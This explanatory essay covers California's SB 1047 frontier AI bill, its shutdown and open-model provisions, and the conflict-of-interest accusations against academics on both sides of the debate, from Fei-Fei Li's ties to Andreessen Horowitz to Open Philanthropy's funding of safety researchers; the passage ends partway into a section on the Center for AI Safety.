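# Conflict-of-interest charges against academics in the fights over frontier AI bills and open models

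## Why professors mattered in the fight over SB 1047, and what a conflict of interest is

In 2024 California's legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable artificial intelligence models. University researchers became leading voices on both sides, and each side accused the other's professors of speaking for the people who paid them. Supporters said that academics who opposed the bill spoke for venture capital and large technology companies, while opponents said that academics who supported it depended on Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group. The dispute also covered open-weight models, which developers cannot recall because anyone can download their trained parameters (or "weights"). Most people in the debate called these models "open source".

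### What SB 1047 required

SB 1047 was a frontier bill, one that places safety duties on the developers of the most capable AI models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations, costing more than $100 million at market prices. Someone who fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only above a second threshold, which included $10 million of computation. In June 2024, the main threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any existing model, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for legislators.

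Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", and write a safety plan. The plan had to describe how the developer would test the model and when it would shut the model down, and the developer had to publish a redacted copy. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk of such a harm was unreasonable. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

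The critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. If a violation led to death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the state attorney general could sue for damages and a penalty. The maximum penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training computation for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model just at the threshold, a first penalty could be up to $10 million.

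### Why people read it as a rule about open models

None of these duties singled out open-weight models, but the shutdown duty seemed to affect them most. A company can shut down a model running on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, it can't shut down the copies on other people's machines. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. The draft at the time exempted some licensed copies, but the Chamber found the exemption too hard to interpret to be much reassurance.

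The committee's amendments in June 2024 narrowed the shutdown duty. Among copies and modified versions, it now covered only those "controlled by a developer", so it did not extend to a copy on a stranger's computer. The final text applied the same limit to the original model. The committee's staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", since downloaded models would contain no "immutable kill switch". In August, however, TIME reported that some critics still believed the bill would require one.

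A second worry, about the bill's effect on open models, had a stronger basis. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm also covered risks from the model's derivatives, including versions that other people had fine-tuned below the threshold. The developer of a closed model can monitor customers and cut off access, but a developer who releases open weights has to judge beforehand what strangers might later turn the model into. Opponents who signed the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* conceded that the bill banned no existing open model, but they described it as "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who backed the bill, drew the opposite conclusion from this lack of control. Kohler (2024) reported in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that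 Bengio believed open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm, which terms of service cannot remove.

### From introduction to veto

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The vote was 32 to 1. Organised opposition grew over the summer. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reported that by mid-July Wiener was trading public letters with two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator.

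Wiener amended the bill again on 15 August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, lists the changes. Wiener removed the penalty of perjury for false safety certificates, dropped the plan for a new regulatory division, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance", and the $10 million floor for fine-tuning became permanent. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate gave its final approval the next day. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Wiener's office, gives the Senate vote as 29 to 9.

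Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, more specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that California should act before a catastrophe. A narrower law by Wiener, SB 53, followed in 2025.

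Both camps included people from inside and outside the AI industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, along with the Chamber of Commerce and two prominent California Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it, along with actors' and service workers' unions and more than a hundred employees of leading AI firms. Anthropic, another developer, won some amendments and then judged the bill good on balance. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, endorsed the aim of responsible AI development and asked for changes to protect open source.

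Three organisations recur in the charges against academics. One is Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which raises money from investors and buys stakes in young companies. In a letter to Wiener that August, the firm reported more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI development firms, including open-source developers (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It argued that the bill would burden startups and favour closed models, and it set up a website urging citizens to write to legislators against the bill. Companies it partly owned would avoid the bill's costs if it failed.

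Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker and a large funder of AI safety work. It has well-known ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Part of that movement treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Open Philanthropy said it wanted to reduce such risks, and a frontier AI bill was one way to do that.

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit that Goldman says is funded in part by Open Philanthropy. In 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Its lobbying arm, the CAIS Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047. In California, a bill's co-sponsors are the outside groups that formally back it.

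### Why both sides needed professors

Legislators had to decide questions that they could not settle themselves, such as whether a model ten times larger than any yet built would help someone make a biological weapon, and how much fine-tuning would turn a safe model into a dangerous one. The Assembly committee's staff tried to answer the second question. They compared the size of GPT-4's training data, about 13 trillion tokens (word fragments), with OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or about 200,000 tokens. The GPT-4 figure came from leaked specifications that the staff admitted might be unreliable. They concluded that the bill's fine-tuning threshold might be far too high, and proposed that a state agency adjust it later.

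Researchers had no settled body of results to offer, and Lofgren objected that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy. When evidence is thin, the reputation of the person interpreting it matters more, and both sides made use of that. The committee's analysis introduced Stuart Russell of Berkeley as co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as among the field's most cited researchers. Wiener's office called Bengio and Hinton the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Among the bill's opponents, the Chamber of Commerce published a notice, CalChamber (2024), promoting an article against the bill by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and a statement of opposition by researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. Andreessen Horowitz also urged Wiener to heed the concerns of "entrepreneurs, experts, and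 academics".

Professors were in demand for their apparent independence as well as their expertise, since the companies also employed plenty of experts. A university title suggests that a person's salary does not depend on the outcome, whereas a company engineer's employer has money at stake. In the supporters' best-known letter, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) drew on both kinds of authority. They signed with their university posts, described themselves as among "the experts who understand these systems most", and answered "AI investors" who had dismissed the risks as science fiction. The Californian researchers who opposed the bill also claimed a "researcher-centric" perspective, and complained that the bill would deter the open releases their own work relied on.

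In this field it is hard to find one person with both expertise and independence. People who know frontier models well have often worked for a company that builds them. Hinton had worked for Google, and Yann LeCun, an eminent opponent of SB 1047, was Meta's chief AI scientist. People who study the dangers of these models need funders who care about those dangers.

Both sides kept appealing to professors after the veto. Newsom promised to work with academia on a replacement, and Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that Li would lead the researchers Newsom had in mind. In their press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action quoted Wiener's retort that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted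 the bill. The groups also counted more than 70 academic researchers among its supporters and offered journalists interviews with Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig.

### Conflict of interest and the four accusations

Much of the careful thinking about conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies have long paid doctors and researchers who judge their products. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a widely used 2009 account by an expert committee of the National Academies, defines a conflict of interest as a situation that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the work, such as the patient's welfare or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include income, promotion, recognition and loyalty to friends,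 and most of them are legitimate. Policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate, but the committee said explicitly that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests.

By this definition, a conflict exists whether or not it has influenced anyone. For a professor advising a legislature, the primary interest is presumably to give an honest and competent judgment. Secondary interests might be shares, a consultancy, the hope of another grant or the good opinion of colleagues. SB 1047 reserved two seats on a nine-member oversight board for academics with expertise in AI. Its conflict-of-interest rule barred all board members from holding a financial interest in a company the board regulated, but did not cover people who wrote to the governor about the bill.

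In political argument, people often use "conflict of interest" for four different accusations: that someone has a tie to an interested organisation, that she hid it, that it biased her, and that she lied because of it. To see how these differ, suppose a town council must choose between copper and plastic for its new water pipes, and a chemistry professor who owns shares in a plastic-pipe company writes to recommend plastic.

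A share register is enough to prove that she has a tie, and she would have it even if she had recommended copper. If her letter to the council mentions the shares, the accusation that she hid them is false, but she still has a conflict of interest. If the letter leaves them out, the council lacked information it would have wanted. The omission alone doesn't prove that she meant to conceal the shares, because she may have forgotten them or thought them too few to matter.

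To call her biased is to claim that her shares led her to read the studies of plastic pipe more favorably than she otherwise would have. She could be biased and still sincere, since this kind of influence can work without a person's knowledge. Bias is also the accusation that outsiders are least able to prove, which the National Academies' committee gave as a reason for policies to judge circumstances rather than motives. Owning the shares doesn't prove bias, since she may have bought them because she already thought plastic was the better material. Investors and foundations also tend to back people who agree with them, so the same problem arises with both camps in the fight over SB 1047.

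Accusing her of lying means claiming that she wrote that plastic was safe while believing it was unsafe. That claim requires evidence of what she believed, such as a private message that contradicts the letter. Thompson (2009) argues in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that once a secondary interest has distorted someone's judgment, the result is a different and more serious wrong than a conflict of interest, and may amount to dishonesty or even bribery.

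A good answer to one of these accusations may not answer another. If the chemist can show that she has recommended plastic for twenty years, since long before she owned any shares, she has a strong reply to the charge of bias, but she still hasn't explained why her letter left the shares out. If she sells the shares, which is known as divestment, she removes the conflict from her future advice, but the council can't learn from the sale why she wrote the first letter.

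## The charge that academic opponents spoke for investors and technology companies

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, several writers who had supported the bill argued that the AI industry had defeated it with help from a respected academic. They meant Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who had written against the bill in Fortune. Li had co-founded an AI company backed by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), but her article mentioned neither. A similar question arises about professors who signed a public letter against the bill under their university titles while they held senior posts at technology companies.

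### Li's article and World Labs

Li made three main claims in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* (2024), which appeared on 6 August. She said the bill would punish developers for misuse they couldn't foresee, because it held a model's original developer liable along with the person who misused it. She said it would "shackle" open-source development by requiring a "kill switch" in every model above the threshold, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that might be deleted. And she said it would cripple research in universities and the public sector, where students and academics study open-weight models and have far less data and computing power than large companies.

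She also called the threshold arbitrary and complained that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Academic models fell below the threshold at the time, but she warned that the bill would cover them if public investment grew. She said she was not against regulating AI and offered to work with Senator Wiener on different legislation.

Li's company, World Labs, builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes and reason about them. On 4 May 2024 Reuters reported, in *Stanford AI leader Fei-Fei Li building 'spatial intelligence' startup*, that she had raised money for a new company, and three of its sources named a16z as an investor. a16z declined to comment and Li did not respond. Two days later Goldman (2024), in *The ‘godmother’ of AI is getting into the startup game*, repeated the news in Fortune, which published Li's article three months later. In July, SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer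 Fei-Fei Li reportedly raises $100M for new spatial intelligence startup* (2024) relayed a Financial Times report that World Labs had raised about $100 million in two rounds, the second of which valued it at more than $1 billion.

World Labs did not confirm its funding until 13 September, more than five weeks after Li's article. Reuters' *'AI godmother' Fei-Fei Li raises $230 million to launch AI startup* (2024) put the total at $230 million and reported that a16z had led the initial funding jointly with two other firms. The company would not give its valuation, and the reports do not give a16z's share of the money. When Li's article came out, neither World Labs nor a16z had announced the investment, but an attentive reader of the business press could have known about it.

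Li's relationship with a16z went beyond funding. In *What's In a World?* (2024), two of the firm's partners, Martin Casado and Sarah Wang, wrote that they had known Li for nearly two decades, that she had advised the firm on AI many times, and that she had approached them about World Labs in 2023. By the time they wrote this, Casado was working part-time from World Labs' offices. He was also a prominent opponent of SB 1047, and Fortune reported in December 2024 that he called it the worst of the AI bills then in circulation. He said that he ought to be a voice in such debates but not drive them, and admitted that he had been "actually driving the conversation".

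### The charge in its authors' words

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, wrote that Li had given the industry's Democratic allies in Congress "a big assist" by falsely claiming that the kill switch would effectively destroy the open-source community. He added that neither Fortune nor the politicians who cited her had mentioned her company or its backer, which he described as the fund behind "a scorched-earth smear campaign" against the bill. (If he meant Fortune as a whole, he was mistaken, since Goldman had named the investor there in May. He was right about Li's article.)

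An opinion article in The Guardian went further, saying that Li had "parroted" a16z's "misleading talking points" without disclosing that the firm backed her company. *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, published in the journalist Shakeel Hashim's newsletter Transformer, said that the campaign against the bill "relied on outright lies" and that "even" Li had joined in with a false argument about open source. The article did not mention her company, World Labs.

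These writers accused Li of different things. Lovely's complaint was mainly about disclosure. The word "parroted" implies that Li took her arguments from her investor, which is an accusation of bias or worse. Transformer's wording comes close to calling her a liar, but it offers evidence only that her claim was wrong.

Lovely also argued in Jacobin that AI companies do not want to be liable for the harm their models cause but can't say so openly, so they make other arguments, often against versions of the bill that do not exist. A professor would be useful to such a campaign because she could make those arguments without appearing to have a company's motives. Li's article fits this account in one respect that her critics could have pressed harder. She named "little tech" among the bill's victims and worried about "budding coders and entrepreneurs" without saying that she was an entrepreneur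 herself, so a reader would have assumed she was speaking about startups as an outsider.

### From Fortune to Congress and the governor

On 15 August, eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, led by Zoe Lofgren, wrote to Newsom opposing the bill. Lovely says their letter prominently cited Li, and the Guardian article says a partner at a16z was the first to publish it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, followed on 16 August with a statement that the Longterm Wiki preserves. She referred "interested parties" to Li, a Stanford scholar "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher", and linked to Li's warning about the bill.

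Pelosi's statement also called Li "widely credited with being the 'Godmother of AI'". The same words appear in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*, a summary that the California Chamber of Commerce published the day after Li's article. Fortune had used the phrase first, in its line introducing Li. Both could have copied it from there, so the shared wording does not show that a business lobby supplied Pelosi's text.

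The members of Congress did not need Li for their arguments. Lofgren had already written to Wiener on 7 August, one day after Li's article, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI system "if the developer could pull the plug at any time", and that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse. She cited an academic paper on open models and a federal report from July, but not Li. According to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, the eight members then repeated Lofgren's points that safety methods were still immature and that the bill prioritised hypothetical risks over demonstrable ones. Li contributed her standing, which Pelosi drew on in her statement.

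It is also hard to say how much that standing mattered. The Guardian article gives other possible reasons for the politicians' opposition, including that the industry had given three of the letter's signers more than $4 million in political contributions over their careers, and that Pelosi's husband owned technology shares. Pelosi's spokesperson replied that Pelosi owned no stocks and had no prior knowledge of the transactions. The article includes no reply from Li.

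On 29 September, the day of the veto, the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named Li first among three people who would help the state design guardrails for AI. The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The three became the leaders of a group that by December called itself the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. In Lovely's account, Li had written an article that helped to defeat the bill and would now advise on its replacement.

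World Labs had confirmed a16z's investment 16 days before the veto, so the governor's office could have known about it. In Fortune's report on the veto, Brice mentioned World Labs and its $230 million in the same passage as Li's article, but didn't mention a16z. The appointment shows that Newsom valued Li's advice. It is weaker evidence that her article changed his mind, because his main objection in the veto message was that the bill left out small models that might be dangerous, while Li feared that it would eventually reach models built in universities.

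### What Li stood to lose

SB 1047 probably did not threaten World Labs directly, at least at first, which weakens the case against Li. The bill's $100 million threshold was about as much as World Labs had reportedly raised by July 2024 and nearly half of the funding it announced in September. The company could have become subject to the bill for less money by fine-tuning someone else's covered model, but in June 2024 no model that large existed yet.

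This reply has weakened with time. In February 2026 World Labs (2026) announced another $1 billion in funding, enough to pay for several training runs at the threshold. A founder with large ambitions might have anticipated such costs. Li might also have had an indirect interest in the outcome, because her company relied on an investor that was campaigning against the bill. She might have wanted to keep its goodwill for later funding rounds, or felt loyal to people she had known for years, and either motive would count as a secondary interest.

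Geoffrey Hinton, another World Labs investor, took the opposite position. Verdict's account of the September funding lists him among the company's backers. He signed the letter in favour of SB 1047 with Bengio and colleagues on 7 August, the day after Li's article. His example shows that someone could hold a stake in World Labs and still support the bill. It is weaker evidence about Li's own position because she, unlike Hinton, had founded the company and had to work with a16z to build it.

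Li's defenders can also point to her earlier statements. In the spring of 2024 she was pressing the federal government for a "moonshot" investment in public AI research. Goldman's May article quotes her telling the Washington Post that industry concentrates on technology "that is profit-driven", while public-sector AI aims at public goods. This would be an unusual argument for a spokesperson for venture capital to make. Li's third claim about SB 1047, that it would hurt academic research, continues the same campaign. Her article asked for more public spending on AI as well as less regulation of it.

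Parts of Li's article resemble a16z's arguments. In June, another a16z partner, Anjney Midha (2024), had warned in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that the bill made developers liable for what others did with their models. In its letter to Wiener of 2 August, a16z (2024) had complained of "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". But these objections were common by then. On 15 July, Fortune had already listed Li among the bill's critics, together with Andrew Ng, a founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun of Meta. Mozilla, which has no obvious reason to repeat a16z's arguments, made a similar complaint about liability. Because many opponents shared these arguments, their appearance in Li's article is poor evidence of where she got them.

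### The mistake about the shutdown rule

Li's critics had a stronger case when they said she had misdescribed the bill. She wrote that programmers would fear that the programs they "download and build on will be deleted". But the June amendments had already limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controlled, so it did not cover an open-weight model that a student had downloaded to a university computer. The bill also did not require anyone to delete such a copy.

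Some of the criticism relies on a later text than the one Li had. In early August, the bill explicitly limited the shutdown rule to models within the developer's control only for copies and derivatives. The legislature added the same limit for the original model in the final version. Sunny Gandhi, in *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats from a co-sponsor of the bill, could therefore state that the rule applied only to models within the original developer's control. But the amended text Li had already protected downloaded copies, which were the subject of her argument.

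Li's claim about liability was also too broad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus singled it out in an open letter to her, saying that her article did not match his understanding of the bill and offered too little as an alternative. The "budding coders" she worried about were in little danger of being sued as developers of a covered model, because few of them could afford the $100 million needed to train one. Marcus treated the article as a mistake by a colleague he respected.

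Li could have better supported her worry about students losing access to open models by citing the bill's test for releasing a model instead of the kill switch. The test covered versions that strangers might later make, so a cautious company could well have decided to keep its weights private.

The mistake would suggest that she was repeating someone else's script if only a16z and its allies had made it. But Lofgren made much the same argument the next day, and TIME found critics who still believed in the kill switch later that month. The belief may have spread from a16z's campaign, or from people who had read the bill before June and had not gone back to it. A busy professor could have picked it up either way, whether or not an investor backed her. When Gandhi addressed the members of Congress, he said that their errors echoed industry talking points but left open whether the errors were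 intentional.

### The veto letter

The professors who signed the *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* raise a different problem, because some of them had jobs at the companies in question. The letter, a short appeal to Newsom that anyone could sign online, argued that the bill would stifle open-source development and chill investment. In September 2024 it had 228 signatures, including a few duplicates. Most signatories were company founders, executives and engineers, but the first three, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, were listed as professors at Berkeley. LeCun was number 208, listed as a professor of computer science at New York University.

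Stoica and Zaharia also co-founded Databricks, which sells software for managing data and building AI models. Stoica was its executive chairman and Zaharia its chief technology officer. Verdict names Databricks' venture arm among the investors in Li's company, World Labs. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and has since started his own company, AMI Labs. Meta opposed the bill, released its Llama models openly, and was among the large companies the bill was most likely to cover. LeCun's employer therefore had a direct interest in a veto, and he was more closely connected to the bill's costs than Li was through World Labs.

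Each entry on the list gives a name, a title and an organisation, and none mentions shares or other financial interests. Several people gave their title as "Mr" or "Dr" instead of a job title, which suggests that the form had a box for each item and little explanation of what to put there. A professor who filled it in quickly might have listed a university post without meaning to conceal anything.

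But the form allowed more than one affiliation. A doctoral student listed both the University of Pittsburgh and the chipmaker AMD, and a co-founder of the software company Zapier added the ARC Prize, an AI competition. Three other signers gave Meta as their employer. Stoica, Zaharia and LeCun could presumably have named their companies too, which would have given a governor's aide reading the list more information.

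There are innocent reasons for leaving a company out. An executive who names an employer may seem to be signing on its behalf, and a professor may prefer to sign personally. Anyone who followed the debate also knew that LeCun worked for Meta, since Fortune had introduced him in July as the company's chief scientist, without mentioning New York University. This defence is weaker for Stoica and Zaharia, who were well known among computer scientists but probably less so in the governor's office.

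The letter's signatures also made it clear that investors and technology companies wanted a veto. Two a16z partners and the chief technology officer of its cryptocurrency arm signed under their company titles, as did employees of Google, Nvidia and IBM. But the letter did not show which of the professors also belonged to the industry. The entries for Stoica and Zaharia look just like those of academics who may have had no company, such as an assistant professor at UC Santa Cruz or a doctoral student at UC San Diego.

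Some signers' comments also shared wording. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would "kill open-source development of models which is essential for AI research". An adjunct professor at UCLA used almost the same sentence, including the reference to AI safety at the end. One may have copied the other, or both may have copied a third person. People who sign petitions often copy wording, so similar phrases are weak evidence that somebody paid for them.

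### Researchers without a known company stake

Many academic opponents had no known company stake, including those who signed a separate statement from the University of California. CalChamber described the signers as ranging from faculty to graduate students, though those from Stanford and the University of Southern California were all postdocs or graduate students. The signers said the bill would bring "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits", and objected that forecasts of AI risk and measurements of dangerous capabilities lacked a scientific basis.

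They also complained about "the insufficiency of near-term carve outs for open-weight models". This objection was more careful than Li's, because they acknowledged that the bill gave open models some protection and argued that it was not enough. Whether or not they were right, they reached Li's general conclusion about open source without relying on her mistake.

The Chamber of Commerce, whose members had money at stake, publicised the statement. That is not evidence of a tie between the Chamber and the researchers, because the Chamber could quote their work without asking them. Neither the Guardian article nor Transformer accuses the group of anything. The signers did have an interest of another kind, since a graduate student who studies open-weight models needs companies to keep releasing them. They stated that interest openly, and it also gave them practical knowledge of how a decline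 in open releases would affect research.

The AI Alliance is a more ambiguous case. IBM and Meta launched the coalition with more than 50 other founding members and collaborators, including companies such as Intel, Oracle and Hugging Face and universities such as Berkeley, Yale and Cornell. It raised concerns about SB 1047 in May 2024, and later issued a statement on behalf of "members of the AI Alliance" in general, saying that a veto "would allow for a more balanced approach". A critic could fairly say that IBM and Meta had set up a body whose list of universities made their lobbying look more disinterested.

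The coalition was open about the companies' role, however, and its website names IBM and Meta as its founders. The membership list is also weak evidence of any university's position. It includes NASA and the European physics laboratory CERN, which are unlikely to have taken a position on a Californian bill. Berkeley was a member, but its professor Stuart Russell was one of the bill's best-known supporters. Gandhi's reply to the House Democrats quotes another Berkeley professor, AnnaLee Saxenian, who studies the economy of Silicon Valley and dismissed the fear that reasonable regulation would drive companies away. It is unclear from the statement whether the universities were asked to approve it.

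### What is documented and what is inferred

Li's tie to a16z is documented, but her article did not mention it. Stoica, Zaharia and LeCun also held documented company posts, which they left off the veto letter. All four had a conflict of interest in the sense used here, because their roles could have biased a judgment that others relied on. But the evidence that those roles produced their opinions is circumstantial.

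The timing doesn't show whether Li's ties to a16z shaped her view of SB 1047. She approached the firm about her company in 2023, and Wiener didn't introduce the bill until February 2024, so there is no earlier view of the bill to compare. It is also unclear which way the influence ran. Li and Casado had known each other since her early days at Stanford, and she had advised his firm on AI. They may have come to share a view of regulation long before there was a company to invest in, or a16z may have liked the company partly because it liked how she thought.

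A draft of the article with an investor's edits, or a message in which Li privately doubted what she published, would support the harsher accusations, but her critics quote nothing of the kind. Their evidence is an undisclosed tie and an error that happened to help her investor's side, and both are compatible with Li having believed what she wrote. The omission still mattered to readers such as Pelosi's, who were told to look to Li as a scholar and had reason to want to know that she was also running a company funded by one of the bill's chief opponents.

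## The charge that academic supporters depended on safety funders

The supporters of SB 1047 also had a wealthy backer, Open Philanthropy, which had spent years funding research on catastrophic risks from AI. Journalists were asking about its influence in Washington before Senator Wiener introduced the bill. In 2024 the bill's opponents asked similar questions about the people who had helped draft it, and those questions applied equally to some of the professors who endorsed it.

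### Open Philanthropy's fellows in Washington

In the autumn of 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" in 2022, and nearly $3 million of it went to the first group of fellows. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow for AI or biosecurity. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, wanted to require licences for developers of advanced AI, and the fellow in his office had come straight from OpenAI.

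The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress, but Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to it. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or help draft laws that might benefit the funder. In his view, the AI industry was placing its own staff in Congress, which he called "a conflict of interest."

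Open Philanthropy is a charity, so this objection relied on its connections to AI companies. The charity had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more worried that paying the fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby using a seemingly independent foundation to supply Congress with foreign policy experts.

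Two computer scientists, Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, made a different complaint. They feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. They also feared that a licensing system would protect the few companies able to comply. Neither wanted less regulation. This early version of the charge came partly from academics who thought the safety funders were steering Congress towards the wrong rules.

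Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He denied that money motivated the organisation, its donors or the people it funded. He said the grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would cost rich companies the most.

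Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that the programme did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. He did not answer when Politico asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In a document last updated in 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks", but that candidates did not need any particular worldview.

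Levine's reply addressed financial motives better than ideological ones. Open Philanthropy openly wanted to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, and a fellow who hoped to keep working in AI safety had a reason to please it even if nobody stood to profit. But Politico did not identify a clause in any bill that a fellow had written to suit the funder. Blumenthal's office and one other each said that its senator made his own decisions, and a third said that its fellow had little involvement in AI policy.

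The closest parallel in the article to the later dispute about professors is the case of RAND, a large research institute. Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023, most of it for biosecurity. Critics have since accused Open Philanthropy of paying for weak evidence about bioweapons in that field. In April 2023, a RAND scientist, Jeff Alstott, circulated a detailed plan for licensing AI developers, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he made this request because the plan was unfinished, and that its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions.

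### From Washington to Sacramento

Garry Tan, the chief executive of Y Combinator, applied the argument to SB 1047. Goldman reported in July 2024 that Tan had replied "EA just doing EA things" to a list of the bill's supporters with links to effective altruism (EA), including groups funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

Tan implied that the groups on the list shared an ideology, so a legislator should not be impressed by their number. He did not accuse anyone of hiding money or of changing their views to get it. His worry is reasonable, and it also applies to professors. Open Philanthropy had given money to CAIS, to Stuart Russell's research centre in Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. A legislator who heard the same warning from CAIS, Russell and Bengio might have counted three independent opinions. If the funding had helped to bring their views together, their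 agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed, even if all of them were sincere.

The financial half of Politico's case applied less well to SB 1047. Raji had worried about licensing, but the bill did not require a licence, as the professors who supported it pointed out in their August letter. OpenAI opposed the bill. In June 2024 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had the closest ties to Open Philanthropy, said that regulation of this kind was premature. The blogger who writes Astral Codex Ten supported the bill and enjoyed watching Google, Meta and OpenAI campaign against what its critics had called a big-company plot.

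In mid-July, the critics found a supporter of SB 1047 with a financial stake in it, which they needed to argue that someone would profit from the bill.

### How much of the bill CAIS wrote

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a biography for a conference in Singapore. He is not a professor and has made his career outside universities. But he was the best-known researcher among the bill's sponsors, and the case against him became the main example of a conflict of interest on the supporters' side.

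Brandon Gorrell of Pirate Wires, an online magazine, made that case in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (2024). One copy of the article is dated 19 June and another 19 July, but the July date must be right because the article mentions testimony Hendrycks gave on 2 July. Gorrell claimed that the CAIS Action Fund, the centre's lobbying arm, had written SB 1047 "in all but name".

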